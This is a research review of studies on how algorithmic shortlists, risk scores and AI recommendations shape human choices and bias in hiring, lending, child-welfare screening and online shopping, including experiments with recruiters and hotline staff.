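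On a hiring platform, a tool's rankings can also shape the data behind its next rankings. If the site lists men first, customers hire more men, the men collect more completed jobs and reviews, and the tool then lists them first again because of those records. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) uses rankings from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and notes that such feedback loops may have influenced those rankings.

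Language models add another source of bias, because details that have little to do with the job can sway them. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a pool of applicants in which one met all three requirements for a job and the others met two. They then added something to a weaker applicant's résumé, such as praise from a chief executive or a competing offer from Google. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the weaker applicant, even though they could identify the best one. A human recruiter might reasonably count some of the additions, such as a degree from MIT, so not every switch was a clear mistake. But some groups have better access to famous universities and influential referees, and a tool that overvalues these will favour those groups.

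A model's choice between two applicants can also depend on who else is in the pool. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two applicants with opposite strengths. Adding a decoy, a slightly worse version of one applicant, usually made the models more likely to choose that applicant. Warning the models about decoys in the instructions did not remove the effect. With GPT-3.5, the effect was stronger when the decoy had the same gender as the applicant it resembled.

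Deleting race or gender from applications doesn't prevent bias, because other details still indicate them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had three language models rank résumés that signalled race through names and club memberships. White candidates took between 61% and 84% of the top places, depending on the job's pay and whether they were competing with Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates.

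### Recommendations that favour one race

Wilson and colleagues then tested how people use recommendations with this degree of bias. They recruited people in the US to screen applicants for 16 occupations and obtained usable data from 528 participants. Eight occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

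In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were men from one other group. The fifth lacked the qualifications for the job, which disguised the purpose of the study and helped the researchers spot participants who were not paying attention. The other four were about equally qualified. ChatGPT wrote their work histories. The researchers then asked 40 people to rate these and kept the ones with the most similar ratings.

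Participants first completed a round without AI, then three rounds with simulated AI recommendations, in random order. Neutral recommendations named one White man and one man from the other group. Severely biased recommendations named both men from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased recommendations favoured White men for some participants, at the rates found in the real models, and favoured the other group at the same rates for the rest.

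Choosing three of four qualified men means taking two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often the two were the White men. They excluded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate or an error had affected the recommendations, leaving 1,526 of 2,300 rounds. The table gives their estimates for the participants, with the AI's rate of favouring White men in brackets.

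| Recommendations | Mostly White choices, well-paid jobs | Mostly White choices, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% (50%) | 53.7% (50%) |
| Moderately biased towards White men | 75.0% (73.7%) | 70.4% (76.5%) |
| Moderately biased towards other men | 25.0% (26.3%) | 22.7% (23.5%) |
| Only White men | 90.4% (100%) | 84.8% (100%) |
| Only other men | 9.3% (0%) | 13.8% (0%) |

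Both without AI and with neutral recommendations, people chose the two groups about equally often. For poorly paid jobs the two figures were 12 points apart, but the difference was not statistically significant. With moderately biased recommendations, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. With severely biased recommendations, they followed the AI slightly less closely, but for well-paid jobs they still chose mostly from the favoured group about 90% of the time, whichever group that was.

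The results for moderate bias are less certain than those for severe bias. Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased recommendations and either neutral ones or none were not statistically significant. The round without AI always came first, so practice may have affected the comparisons with that round, though not those with neutral recommendations.

The 90% is a share of rounds, not of interviews. A participant who accepted both recommendations in every round would still have had one place left for a man from the other group. When 90.4% of rounds end with a White majority, each qualified White man has a 95% chance of an interview and each qualified man from the other group has a 55% chance, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.58.

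All five résumés stayed on the screen, so participants could always go against the advice, as could the investors choosing between two index funds. A shortlist containing only the men the AI favoured would have prevented that.

The four candidates were also equally qualified, so a participant who could find no difference between them had little reason to reject the AI's suggestion and might have assumed it was based on something they had missed. The researchers had told participants only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient. The results don't show how many people would follow an AI's recommendation to pass over a clearly better candidate because of his race.

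### What made a difference, and what did not

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the others took it afterwards. The test estimates how closely people associate a race with high or low status from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Those who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour candidates who went against the stereotype, for example Black candidates for well-paid jobs.

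The evidence for this effect is weak. The order of the tasks significantly affected how people treated well-paid and poorly paid jobs overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The estimate also averages over rounds with and without AI, so it can't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased recommendation. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, nevertheless suggests that employers may reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training.

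People's scores on the test did not help predict their choices. Neither did their stated beliefs about race and status, their experience of hiring, or their knowledge of how employers use AI. Whether the White men's rivals were Black, Asian or Hispanic also made no clear difference.

Participants' opinions of the AI affected how much it influenced them, but even those who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White men for well-paid jobs when a severely biased AI recommended only their rivals. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, with White men recommended for well-paid jobs and other men for poorly paid ones, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices. Wilson and colleagues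 suggest that training should prepare people for unfamiliar biases as well as obvious ones.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory system

Most employers' decisions don't resemble a four-minute task for online volunteers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

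The applicants in this study were real people. More than 500 members of the public had done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two versions of a decision system. The generic version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version ignored both, although inputs such as income could still act as stand-ins for them.

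Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third had no AI, a third had the generic system and a third had the fair one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The systems graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so the professionals could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

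The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither had much influence on them. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. They also rated the generic system just as fair and accurate as the other.

Ignoring the advice led to worse results. The table shows the average amount repaid on a loan of 100 points and the average number of sums a hired applicant solved.

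| System | Repaid, actual choices | Repaid, if they had followed the AI | Sums, actual choices | Sums, if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Generic | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random choice. The generic system offered the larger gains, so professionals who refused to discriminate would have had to give up some money. The figures may overstate how well both systems performed, because the researchers had no separate data to test them on.

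Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic one it became a preference for men. A weak influence can reverse a small preference. For example, if professionals would otherwise choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs, shifting five of those choices to men leaves women with 47. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment.

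The researchers had asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected choices about equally whether the professionals used the fair system, the generic one or no AI. That eases the worry that prejudiced people might use a fair system's grades as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. It also complicates the conference paper's conclusion that professionals followed the generic system more often when it agreed with them. A simpler reading is that the AI's grade and the person's own preference each have some influence on the choice, so their combined effect is greatest when both favor the same applicant.

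Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and group sessions. They saw it as their job to represent their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even when they thought these unfair. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't explain the behaviour of 1,411 people, but the lack of feedback they described does make a biased system harder to spot.

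Several differences could explain why Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI much more closely than the professionals did. The participants chose between equally qualified candidates, while the professionals chose between applicants who visibly differed in age, education and income. The professionals also knew what each system valued, and they may have trusted their own judgement more because hiring or lending was their job. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

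### Bias that passes through one model and not another

A biased tool doesn't always make people more biased. Peng and colleagues showed people eight biographies and asked them to pick the four that belonged to, for example, surgeons rather than physicians. Each set had equal numbers of men and women in both occupations. Some people worked alone, while others saw recommendations from the researchers' simple word-based model, their neural network, or a program that picked at random.

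Both trained models made people more accurate, but they affected bias differently. People working alone were 9 points better at spotting female paralegals than male ones. With the word-based model, the gap grew to 15 points, while with the neural network it shrank to 3 and was no longer significant. The network's own gap was 11 points, so people did not simply copy its bias.

People accepted the word-based model's wrong answers 70–81% of the time, and the neural network's 50–66% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that the word-based model's choices make more intuitive sense to people because it is simpler. This is a guess, because participants saw only the recommendations, without an explanation or any sign of which model had made them.

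The results for surgeons are harder to interpret. With the word-based model, people were 16 points better at spotting male surgeons than female surgeons, compared with a statistically insignificant 6 points when they had no recommendations. But the gap was also 13 points with the random recommendations, which were not significantly biased. Some of the apparent effect of the biased model may therefore come from receiving any recommendations at all, or from chance.

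### Does a balanced list repair the outcome?

In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether a gender-balanced list leads people to make balanced choices, using 14 professions and more than 4,900 participants. Each participant read eight biographies and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned male and female names at random and included two, four or six women on each list.

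If someone picks four people from a list of four men and four women without regard to gender, the chance of getting exactly two women is 36 in 70, or 51.4%, and the chance of getting four is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The researchers compared this distribution with the choices 100 people made for each profession.

In ten of the 14 professions, people's choices from a balanced list fitted the benchmark. These professions included plumbers (3.5% women in the US at the time), orthopaedic surgeons (5.3%) and software engineers (19.3%). In seven of the ten, choices also matched the unbalanced lists, with women making up about a quarter of those chosen when they were a quarter of the list, and about three quarters when they were three quarters of it. With 100 people per list, chance can move the women's share by nearly four points either way, so these results don't rule out small preferences.

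Four professions were exceptions. Women received 60% of the choices for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, but 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. For gynaecologists, 16 of the 100 participants picked four women, where one or two would have done so by chance. The preference for female gynaecologists and nannies came mostly from female participants and persisted when the number of women on the list changed. Many participants explained that a friend would want a female gynaecologist. Because they were advising a friend who needed a doctor, the result may reflect patients' preferences more than employers'.

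A balanced list also requires enough applicants. If 3.5% of applicants for a plumbing job are women, an employer needs about 114 applications on average to find four women for a list of eight, and more if some of those women are unqualified.

Sühr and colleagues kept the same people on the list and changed only the order. They recruited 1,079 people online to choose helpers for three jobs: moving house, staffing an event and shopping. Each list had seven men and three women, and gave TaskRabbit figures for their completed jobs, positive reviews and reliability. Participants chose four people in order of preference. Each list used one of three orders: TaskRabbit's, which put most of the women in the bottom half; a random order; or a "fair" order, which put women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table shows how often a participant's first choice was a woman.

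| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The fair order brought women's share of first choices close to 30%, their share of the list. Shuffling the names produced half to two thirds of that gain. The effect across all four choices was smaller. Women's share rose from 23.3% with TaskRabbit's order to 28.5% with the fair one for moving jobs, and from 29.9% to 32.4% for event staffing. The fair order would therefore change the result more for an employer with one vacancy than for one with four.

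The fair order helped most when the women's records resembled the men's. In one such set, it raised the women's share of choices for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6%. In a set where the women had better records, they already received more than 40% of the choices, and the fair order added little or nothing.

To look for gender preferences, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, so three men competed with seven women. With the fair order, the three men received 30.9% of choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the three women in the original lists. For event staffing and shopping, the three women had done better than the three men by four to five percentage points. Participants therefore mildly preferred men as movers and women for the other two jobs, and the order of the list did not remove these preferences.

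In a sample of detailed comments, about one in eight participants said they had deliberately aimed for a balance of men and women. A few knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. Most participants said they had not considered gender at all.

A longer list is another possible remedy, which Lucas and colleagues (2021) tested in *A longer shortlist increases the consideration of female candidates in male-dominated domains*. As the title indicates, they measured who was considered rather than who was hired. A longer list gives more women a chance, but a manager with a firm preference for men can still choose a man.

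### When people copy the list and when they resist it

These experiments seem to conflict. In one, people adopted the AI's racial bias almost exactly. In another, they kept choosing female gynaecologists however many men were on the list. The most likely explanation is that people follow a list only when they have no firm preference of their own.

The first half of this explanation rests on Wilson and colleagues' study, in which participants showed no significant racial preference until they saw the AI's biased recommendations. Peng and colleagues' 2019 results also support it, since in half the professions people's choices reflected the proportions of men and women on the list. The best evidence for the second half is Peng and colleagues' finding on gynaecologists and nannies, together with Sühr and colleagues' result for movers. The resistance was partial in every case. For example, when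 the list had equal numbers of men and women, people still chose male gynaecologists 40% of the time.

The explanation is based on comparing experiments with different tasks, most of which did not measure how strong people's preferences were before showing them a list. The Joint Research Centre did, and found that preferences had the same influence with or without AI. This suggests that the effects of the list's bias and the person's preference add up. When the preference is weak, as it was for most professions, the list largely determines the result.

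An employer could find out whether an imbalance in its hiring comes from its shortlists or from its managers' choices by comparing the shortlists with the hires. If women make up 20% of both, the managers are passing on the lists' proportions, and changing the lists should change the hires. If women make up half the names on the lists but only 20% of the hires, rebalancing the lists has already failed, and the employer needs to look at how its managers choose.

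## Records from systems in use

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) used 27 months of records to compare an algorithm's shortlists with recruiters' own choices at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Jobindex's recruiters look for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recruiter who starts on a vacancy first sees 100 CVs picked by an algorithm that compares the text of the job advertisement with that of each CV. She can check this list or skip it. Either way, she can then search the whole database by keyword, location, education and so on, so the shortlist is open. She normally contacts 15 to 25 people.

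The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, counting everyone whose CV was searchable at the time. The table gives the averages of these monthly ratios.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The tool's 100 names | 0.642 |
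| The tool's top names | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – taken from the list | 0.791 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

If a recruiter contacted 23 people, the "top names" are the tool's 23 highest-ranked candidates, who would have been contacted if the software had sent the messages by itself. If men and women each had half the CVs, an even split would be 11.5 women. The top names would include 9.5 women, a recruiter who skipped the list would contact 10.3, and one who used it would contact 10.6.

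The ratios also imply that recruiters who used the list took only about a quarter of their contacts from it, because 0.854 is much closer to 0.876 than to 0.791.

### Why the recruiters did not copy the tool

Unlike the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the Danish recruiters did not simply copy the tool's bias, and several differences could explain why.

They could easily go beyond the list, and mostly did. They also had far more places to fill than participants who chose three people to interview, so they could contact someone the tool had missed without dropping someone it had recommended. And they were professionals, like the participants in the Joint Research Centre's study, who mostly ignored their AI's grades.

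Jobindex also hides each candidate's name, photo, date of birth and gender. A recruiter who sees only qualifications and experience has less opportunity to act on a stereotype, whether her own or the tool's. Jobindex trained the tool on candidates' replies to earlier approaches, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that it picked up biases from when recruiters still saw names and photos.

Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 for the CVs they saw to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention made the selection fairer, and that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realizing it, though that would be difficult with gender hidden. Or the lists and search results may have contained more unsuitable men than unsuitable women, in which case recruiters would raise the ratio just by rejecting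 poor matches.

### Did using the list help?

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together are "more than the sum of its parts", since recruiters who used the list contacted the most balanced groups. (Their text gives the advantage over recruiters who skipped it as 0.063, but the figures in their table differ by 0.041.)

However, recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill. The tool's 100-name lists had a ratio of 0.659 for vacancies where recruiters used them and 0.642 overall, so the ratio for skipped vacancies must have been about 0.61. This gap of nearly 0.05 between the two sets of vacancies existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and it is as large as the advantage the study attributes to using the list. The same calculation for the tool's top names gives a gap of about 0.03. The type of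 vacancy could therefore explain most or all of the advantage.

The high ratio for later searches is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a recruiter would contact the same 13 men and ten women with or without the list. If four of the men and two of the women are on it, she contacts those six first and finds the other nine men and eight women by searching. Women make up 43% of all her contacts but 47% of those she finds by searching, so the list seems to have improved her searches even though it hasn't changed whom she contacts.

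A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable, because the mix of vacancies can't explain the difference. Where recruiters used the list, the tool's top names had a ratio of 0.710, and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854.

The mix affects how to read every ratio in the table, because the comparison is with the whole database, not with people qualified for the job. Men have 81% of the CVs in the electrician category, so a recruiter filling electricians' jobs would contact mostly men even if she had no preference. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within occupations, women were less likely than men to be contacted in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women have most of the CVs. It was 1.39 in executive management, where men have three quarters of the CVs.

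The balance improved over the 27 months for vacancies where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers tentatively suggest that recruiters were learning the tool's strengths and weaknesses. But the tool's lists for those vacancies also became more balanced, and Jobindex didn't retrain it in that time, so the CVs or the vacancies had probably changed.

Many candidates had not stated their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. The method was very accurate when it assigned a gender, but about 23% of CVs still had no label. The trends were the same among candidates who had stated their gender.

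A larger gap is that Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. It knows only that 15% of the people contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not reply. More balanced groups of candidates gave about as many positive replies as other groups, so the replies give no sign that recruiters chose less relevant candidates for the sake of balance, though employers might have judged relevance differently.

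### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Nobody at Jobindex can say which of the tool's suggestions were mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault allowed researchers to identify a different tool's mistakes.

Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family, calculated from records such as past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, investigation becomes the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report. Staff can still see every family, so the system marks families without omitting any.

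The fault made the software read some records as zero. The scores staff saw were usually close to the correct ones, but many were too low and some were too high. Staff did not know about the errors, although they could look up the correct records in the county's database. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct data.

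Hotline staff used more than the displayed score to decide which families to refer for investigation. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who do not see the score, then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. The staff had evidently found families in need whom the tool had scored too low.

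Staff were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the families for whom the screen showed investigation as the default, and 57% of those for whom it showed that default by mistake. Below the highest scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like families with correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as identifying and correcting the tool's mistakes, but staff may not have noticed any. Someone who listened to the call and read the records would have seen more reasons to investigate an underrated family, whatever its score. Staff did not ignore the tool, though. After its introduction, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score made investigation the default, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. Staff most likely gave the score some weight alongside their own information, as in the model where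 the manager's errors are partly independent of the tool's.

Overriding individual scores did not expose the fault quickly. It lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Cheng and Chouldechova also tested a concern from the first study that people who had never worked without the score would be worse at compensating for its errors. Newer staff followed the score more closely than experienced colleagues, but the researchers found no evidence that newer staff compensated less well. With only 11 experienced and 16 newer regular screeners, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

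Staff also often overrode the tool when its fault played no part. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that they agreed with 61% of its default investigations. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners had been told little about the tool and considered it unreliable. General distrust could explain low agreement, but not why staff agreed less often when the default was wrong.

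### Who reduced the racial gap?

Two later studies of the same hotline seem to disagree about whether the tool or the staff reduced racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The staff who used the tool narrowed the gap to 7.1 points, investigating 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children.

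*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares 79,725 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Reports involving Black children had been about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and that gap fell by 3.3 points. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where investigation is usually the default. By this account, the tool narrowed a gap that people had produced. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

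Both findings can be true, because the first compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, and the second compares them with staff working without it. If both are true, staff and the tool together produced a smaller racial gap than either would have alone.

Neither comparison is secure, however. The first relies on a hypothetical policy of investigating every family above a cut-off, which would have covered many more children than staff investigated. With the stricter cut-off for default investigations, the tool's gap would have been 11.7 points. The accuracy figures were even less reliable. When the county supplied corrected data, the tool went from 4.5 points more accurate than staff to two points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion about which was better. The second comparison holds only if investigation rates for Black and white families would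 have moved in parallel without the tool.

### Hiding the score at random

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoids that assumption by studying a randomized trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. The tool showed its score for a random selection of households and hid it for the rest. A family reported again stayed in the same group. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, with or without the score, and decided whether to investigate.

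Children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The result for a broader index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital record, was only just statistically significant.

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who went on to suffer harm and fewer of those in better health, not by investigating more of the children with high scores. The score summarized a family's history but did not include the new allegation. Notes from the discussions suggest that the summary freed the teams to consider what had changed in the family, so the score may have been useful mainly because it directed their attention to information it did not contain.

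Families were randomly assigned to have a visible score or not, so we can attribute the improvement in the trial to the score more confidently than we could from the Allegheny records. The trial had no group in which the tool made decisions alone, which would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they calculated this rather than observing it.

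### A randomized trial in hiring

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on real vacancies at micro1, an online recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. Both tested an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. A recruiter (the curator) drew up the shortlist, and a hiring manager (the final chooser) interviewed the people on it. The manager did not know which applicants' AI ratings the recruiter had seen.

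In the first experiment, all 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the AI's report or to one who saw only the résumé and a score based on its keywords. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

The report helped recruiters find people whose résumés understated their skills. The applicants they shortlisted had lower résumé scores but were more likely to have shown a reasonable level of skill in every area tested. Résumés also often overstated skills. In the second experiment, about a fifth of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of.

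That experiment had 34,493 applicants for one junior post. The researchers invited 25,536 of them to the AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to recruiters, who shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the AI interview group, 19 of the 35 passed the manager's interview, compared with 12 of the 35 in the other group. A difference of seven people could easily be chance, and recruiters also had more applicants to choose from in the first group. Aka and colleagues estimate that the larger pool could account for up to 4.5 points of the 20-percentage-point difference.

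Three quarters of the people invited, 19,133 applicants, never completed the interview. Recruiters could still have shortlisted them but considered only applicants who had completed it.

Random assignment leaves some doubts about these results. The researchers randomized applicants, but each recruiter worked in only one condition, so more skilful recruiters in one group could explain part of the difference. The results may not apply to other jobs, because these were technical and mostly junior, and the AI's report was especially informative for junior applicants in the platform's past data. Passing an interview also doesn't show that an applicant would do the job well.

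### Changing what shoppers see

Online shops can run much larger trials. One field experiment with 23,165 shoppers at two retailers tested whether a list can contain too many good options. The usual recommender filled its list with attractive products, which might make choosing harder. The altered version put a few of the most appealing products first, followed by many weaker ones. It seemed to work as well as the usual list on measures of the choosing process, and there was no sign that it harmed the result.

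This result fits Song and colleagues' argument that people choose more easily when their favourite has weak rivals. It would also fit if most shoppers never looked past the first few products, because the quality of the rest would then hardly matter.

*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports an experiment with 1.6 million shoppers in which the chance of buying something from the list first rose and then fell as the number of products on it grew. The model of the hiring manager doesn't show this decline because, in that model, considering another applicant takes her no effort. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study mentions that people who expect to regret a choice may put it off or abandon it.

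Recommendations can also replace searching. In *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, shoppers who received recommendations used the site's other search tools less and were more likely to buy, mainly because they found products worth more to them. An open list can therefore narrow a search without harming the person searching.

### What chance assignment can settle

In the hiring and child-welfare cases, people looked beyond the tool's ranking. The Danish recruiters found most of their contacts elsewhere, and hotline staff investigated families whom the tool had scored too low. Both groups had another source of information that they could easily use. Recruiters did not look further when it would have meant reading thousands of applications from people with no AI report. Whether people can correct a tool seems to depend heavily on how much work it takes, although no study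 here varied that work directly.

Records alone, however many, can't show whether using a list changes a recruiter's choices or whether recruiters use it for vacancies they would have filled differently anyway. Jobindex could find out by hiding the list for a random half of its vacancies, as the Colorado county hid its scores. If the women-to-men ratio were still higher where recruiters had access to the list, the type of vacancy could not be the reason.

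The groups a trial compares determine what it can show. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two experiments in which French job seekers received recommendations from algorithms assigned at random. Everyone in the first experiment received recommendations, so it could show which algorithm worked better but not whether any of them worked better than no recommendations. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually willing to use recommendations. Even a trial with a suitable comparison group and full participation would rarely show how well the people left off a shortlist would have done in the job.

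## What people who work from such lists say about their control

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) asked 22 US recruiters whether they felt their hiring choices were their own, which records of the CVs they opened can't show. The recruiters took part between September and December 2025, and all had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in their hiring work. Most said that they made the decisions and left only minor tasks to the software. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. But they also described using AI to write job criteria, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarize the candidates they then judged. Surati and colleagues therefore call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions.

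### One vacancy in five stages

Surati and colleagues divide recruiting into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer. The vacancy described here combines the accounts of several recruiters, because the researchers did not follow any one hire through all five stages. Suppose these recruiters all work for our hiring manager, who has one post to fill and will receive 500 applications.

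The manager first talks to a recruiter about the job. A director of recruitment with 27 years' experience said that Google's Gemini transcribes these conversations and sorts them into themes, and that his team uses AI to draft the interview questions and the rubric from this material. "We don't have to do too much beyond that," he said. This step may narrow the field before anyone applies. If the AI turns the manager's passing remark about a software package into a requirement for three years' experience with it, some good candidates will not apply.

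The recruiter then looks for people to approach. Searching candidate databases was the most common AI function in the hiring software that Surati and colleagues examined. People the search misses never become applicants, so they aren't counted as rejected. One recruiter still ran her own keyword searches because they found better candidates. Another was frustrated with the searches ChatGPT wrote for her, but often tried it again later.

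A senior recruiter said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent to the next interview. For our vacancy, with its 500 applications, that would be 75 people, and the other 425 would be rejected. A second recruiter described her screening tool as "basically like a filter" and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. Both women spoke of this as saving time, although this stage eliminates most applicants.

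In interviews, recruiters may ask questions that AI wrote and let AI take the notes. One recruiter said he puts an AI summary of each candidate's answers in the file for the hiring manager. A full transcript is available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read it.

The director with 27 years' experience had also caught his team using an AI-written rubric that nobody had checked. The team had not noticed that its seventh item did not belong. One such item can change the result. If candidate A leads candidate B by 38 points to 36 on the proper items, but A gets one point on the stray item and B gets four, B wins by 40 to 39.

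Finally, the manager chooses whom to offer the job. This is the only stage for which Surati and colleagues found no AI features in the software. People usually mean this stage when they talk about "the decision", so recruiters can truthfully say that a human makes it, even when AI has shaped the previous four stages.

AI can also shortlist someone whom a person would have rejected. A chief executive said she had not wanted to hire one applicant because somebody on the team already knew the applicant. ChatGPT put the applicant on its shortlist, she did well on the take-home assessments, and the chief executive hired her.

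The interviews show where AI could affect a hire, but not how much it did. Surati and colleagues did not compare the AI-written rubrics with what recruiters would have written themselves, and some of the AI-written ones may have been nearly the same.

### Pressure, skills and time saved

Many recruiters had little choice about using the tools. One said her company had set a corporate goal for the next year of using AI to be more productive, and that a leader had told staff to look for ways to use it more. Another said "the company is asking us to use it". A recruitment director believed companies that didn't use AI would die.

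Applicants added to the pressure on recruiters, who said AI had made applying so easy that they received many irrelevant applications, such as one from a salesperson for a content editor's job. They used AI to filter these out, but they also became suspicious of résumés that matched the job too well, and one treated words in bold as a possible sign of AI. Since they no longer trusted the documents, some relied more on gut instinct and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, which can introduce the biases they hoped AI would remove.

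Junior recruiters worried about their skills. One with a year's experience said she never wanted to be unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Another recruiter, who used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't know, compared herself to someone reading from a prompter and knew that proper training would have taught her more. This matters for control because a recruiter who doesn't understand a question can't easily tell whether it is bad.

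Surati and colleagues call this deskilling, but a beginner may be failing to learn a skill rather than losing one. Nobody tested what the recruiters could do without AI. Some recruiters had also learned from AI, including one who could now write an Excel formula that ChatGPT used to write for her.

The reported time savings varied widely. One director said AI saved "60% of your day", while a recruiter with a year's experience said that writing a precise enough prompt could take longer than reading the material herself. Others had new work to do, such as checking whether applicants were real people. Surati and colleagues conclude that the efficiency gains were marginal and did not produce better hires. However, their evidence on placements and staff turnover comes largely from one recruiter, who said that no company had quadrupled its placements and blamed AI-polished applications for people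 leaving soon after they started.

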